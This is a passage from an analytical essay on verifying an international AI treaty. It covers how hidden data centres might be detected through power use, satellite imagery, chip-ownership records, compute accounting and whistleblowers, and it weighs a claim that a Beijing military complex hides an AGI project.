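- Per chip: 10.2 kW ÷ 8 = about 1.3 kW
- For 100,000 chips: 100,000 × 1.3 kW = about 130 megawatts

That is roughly the average power demand of 100,000 American homes, not counting cooling for the building. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so they would need less power to match 100,000 H100s.

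In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data centre would have to be for outsiders to miss it. They use a round figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on a surprisingly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
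| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program identified every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Electricity records can help, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock.

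These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be hard to hide. They studied concealment only briefly, and they say intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

The paper also looks at supply, using Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. The paper attributes 1.12 million of the untraced chips to China. It uses the word "chips", but the unit is probably the H100-equivalent. The figure is close to the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had bought legally or made itself, judging by Epoch AI's smuggling report.

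Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million without a known owner. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose because a cluster of a million H100s would draw about 1,300 megawatts, and they consider even a cluster of 100,000 difficult to hide.

The bound also depends on known owners not hiding anything. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, or about 3 million, though it was looking only for large sites. The data can list a company as the owner of 500,000 chips even if outsiders do not know where many of them are. Ownership data is therefore good evidence against a large secret buyer, but much weaker evidence against a secret site run by a known company.

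### The missing 1.5 percent

The most optimistic estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at every mental task) until 2040. *AI 2040* offers this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, says that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the scenario's main text instead has each government confident, after a year of declarations and inspections, that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

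One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029:

- Chips that inspectors might miss: 1.5% of 200 million = 3 million
- The secret project: 500,000 ÷ 200 million = 0.25%

The secret project would thus use only a sixth of the missing 1.5 percent of chips. That is slightly fewer than smugglers had already taken to China by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. About half of the world's 200 million chips would be doing AI research under inspection, so the open projects would have roughly 200 times as much computing power. The forecasters therefore expect the secret project to fall far behind. Astral Codex Ten reports their estimate that even a project using the full 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

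The forecasters say they are quite uncertain and that members of their team had different intuitions about secret projects. They estimate that a Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This estimate assumes that American officials carry out the plan competently. According to Hamamoto, the forecasters' estimates of the chance that anything like the plan happens range from 3 to 15 percent.

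The AI Futures Project also gives the secret project less than a 10 percent chance of success and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader of its blog objected that China might gain simply by signing the deal, because the deal would slow the United States down. The forecasters also define success too narrowly, as winning a race to superintelligence. A government that only wanted a better tool for espionage would not need to keep up with the rest of the world.

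The 98.5 percent figure is for a search that both governments have agreed to and are helping with, so it is weak evidence of what either one could find today without the other's help.

### Three percent of a million chips

None of these methods would find secret work in a known data centre. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer openly runs 1 million H100s at one site and gives 3 percent of them to a secret state team:

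- Whole site: 1,000,000 × 1.3 kW = 1,300 megawatts
- Secret team: 30,000 × 1.3 kW = 39 megawatts

The team's 39 megawatts are part of the site's 1,300, so the electricity bill does not change. Satellite images show the same roofs and cooling towers as before, and an inspector who counts the chips finds them all at the declared address. A cluster this size in its own building would be three times as large as the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably spot.

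Three percent is also a lot of computing. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second when training a model, and might manage 40 percent of that in practice:

- Team's speed: 30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- Time to reach 10²⁴ operations: 10²⁴ ÷ (1.2 × 10¹⁹) = about 83,000 seconds, or 23 hours

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. This limit is deliberately cautious, and some existing models already exceed it. Still, the team in this example could exceed it within a day.

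An inspector could find the team only through workload records or people. To use the records, the inspector would ask the developer which models, data and code its chips had run. The inspector could rerun part of a reported job on a computer both sides trust and compare the results. Power sensors could help confirm that the chips had been as busy as reported. The inspector would then add up the verified work to see how much of the site's capacity was still unexplained.

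At this site, the secret team would use 21.6 million of the 720 million chip-hours available each month, or 3 percent. But chips also break down, sit idle and repeat interrupted jobs. If the estimate of those ordinary losses could be off by 5 percent of total chip-hours, a 3 percent gap would not prove that a secret team was using the chips. Japan's Tokai plant had the same problem accounting for plutonium.

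The entry for internal research would need the closest attention. Developers try many ideas that fail, and an outsider cannot easily judge how much computing a failed idea should have taken. A state could hide other work under this entry, much as Iran exploited the allowance for losses in its uranium accounts.

Even complete records might leave the purpose of the work unclear. They could show that a team had spent a month looking for weaknesses in a cipher, but not whether it meant to repair the cipher or break it. An inspector would need to know who received the results to determine that.

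Accounting also works only for large projects. According to an analysis Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small. Testing whether an idea works in a large model usually takes many more chips, which inspectors have a better chance of noticing.

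### The people who would know

Scher proposes paying whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Allied inspectors in 1920s Germany paid at most 2.5 percent of the value of what an informer helped them find. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter most in countries where speaking out is unsafe.

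How well this works depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret program has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and that they all decide independently. The chance that at least one of them speaks is then:

- 10 people: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = about 10%
- 30 people: 1 − 0.99³⁰ = about 26%
- 100 people: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = about 63%

At Vector, the Soviet virus institute, about 30 people officially knew that the program was offensive. The chance of a leak would probably be lower than you would expect from that number, because a state would choose people it trusted and could punish anyone who talked. AI may also reduce the number of people involved. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

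The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit rather than wait for someone to come forward, and an AI agreement could do the same. Scher also suggests placing full-time auditors at AI developers, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. He would consider polygraphs too, though scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

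An employee can be mistaken. An engineer who is shut out of a project may have found a state program or just an unreleased commercial product. Whistleblowers would be most useful alongside workload records, because they could tell inspectors which of a million chips to ask about, and the inspectors could then check the claim against the records.

### Signs visible from outside

Without inspectors or an informant, outsiders would have to rely on how the company behaves.

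| Sign | What it might mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Funding that sales and known investors do not explain | A state is paying | Private companies keep their finances confidential, and investors accept years of losses |
| Large research teams with no product | A state gets the results | The research failed, or the company uses the results itself |
| Staff with security clearances | The company does secret work | It has an acknowledged contract for classified systems |
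| Officials who control what researchers publish | A state directs the research | Someone has to fix a security flaw before others learn about it |

One acknowledged defence contract could explain the clearances, the publication limits and some of the money, so these signs should not count as three independent pieces of evidence. Because secret programs are presumably rare among AI companies, most companies that show any one sign would not be hiding one, as with the guarded plants in the earlier example. Being on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is also weak evidence, because the list's criteria are so broad.

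An analyst could learn more by comparing the number of cleared engineers at a developer with the size of its known contracts. Henry Gomberg became suspicious of Israel's nuclear work for a similar reason: the country was training more specialists than its declared projects could use. If a company had $40 million of classified work and 2,000 cleared researchers, the contracts would pay for only $20,000 per researcher, which would be too little to explain why it had so many.

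Public purchasing records can also show which AI systems an army is using. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, studied several hundred Chinese military tenders for a report on how the army and police use DeepSeek. According to Taipei Times (2025), Reuters also found notices and patents showing that army-linked organizations sought or used Huawei chips, but it could not verify all of Cheung's tenders. Such records are good evidence that the Chinese army wants commercial AI, but poor evidence of a secret team inside DeepSeek, because anyone can download the company's models and use them without its help.

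### The Beijing Military City theory

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, speculates that a huge military complex in southwest Beijing could hide a data centre for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Webster's description of the site comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported that it covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction.

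Webster argues that the complex has room for a very large data centre and a lake that could help cool it. The complex's official role would also explain the heavy security. He adds that developers prefer to train a model at one enormous site, because sending data between distant sites slows training.

All of this shows only that the complex could hold a data centre. Webster thinks it is probably a wartime command centre, which would also be large, guarded and partly underground, so these features are weak evidence of a data centre. The argument for a single site may also be getting weaker as developers learn to train models across several.

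Webster acknowledges that his preliminary, non-specialist review found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" at the site. He adds that the Communist Party would try to conceal any evidence of a secret program. That is true, but American analysts used the same reasoning to explain why nobody could find Iraq's mobile laboratories.

The theory also reverses the usual pattern of civilian cover. Observers already assume that the work in Beijing Military City is military and secret, so a data centre there would need no civilian explanation. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, however, 500,000 H100s would draw about 650 megawatts, and an analyst could look for the power lines, substations and cooling equipment to match.
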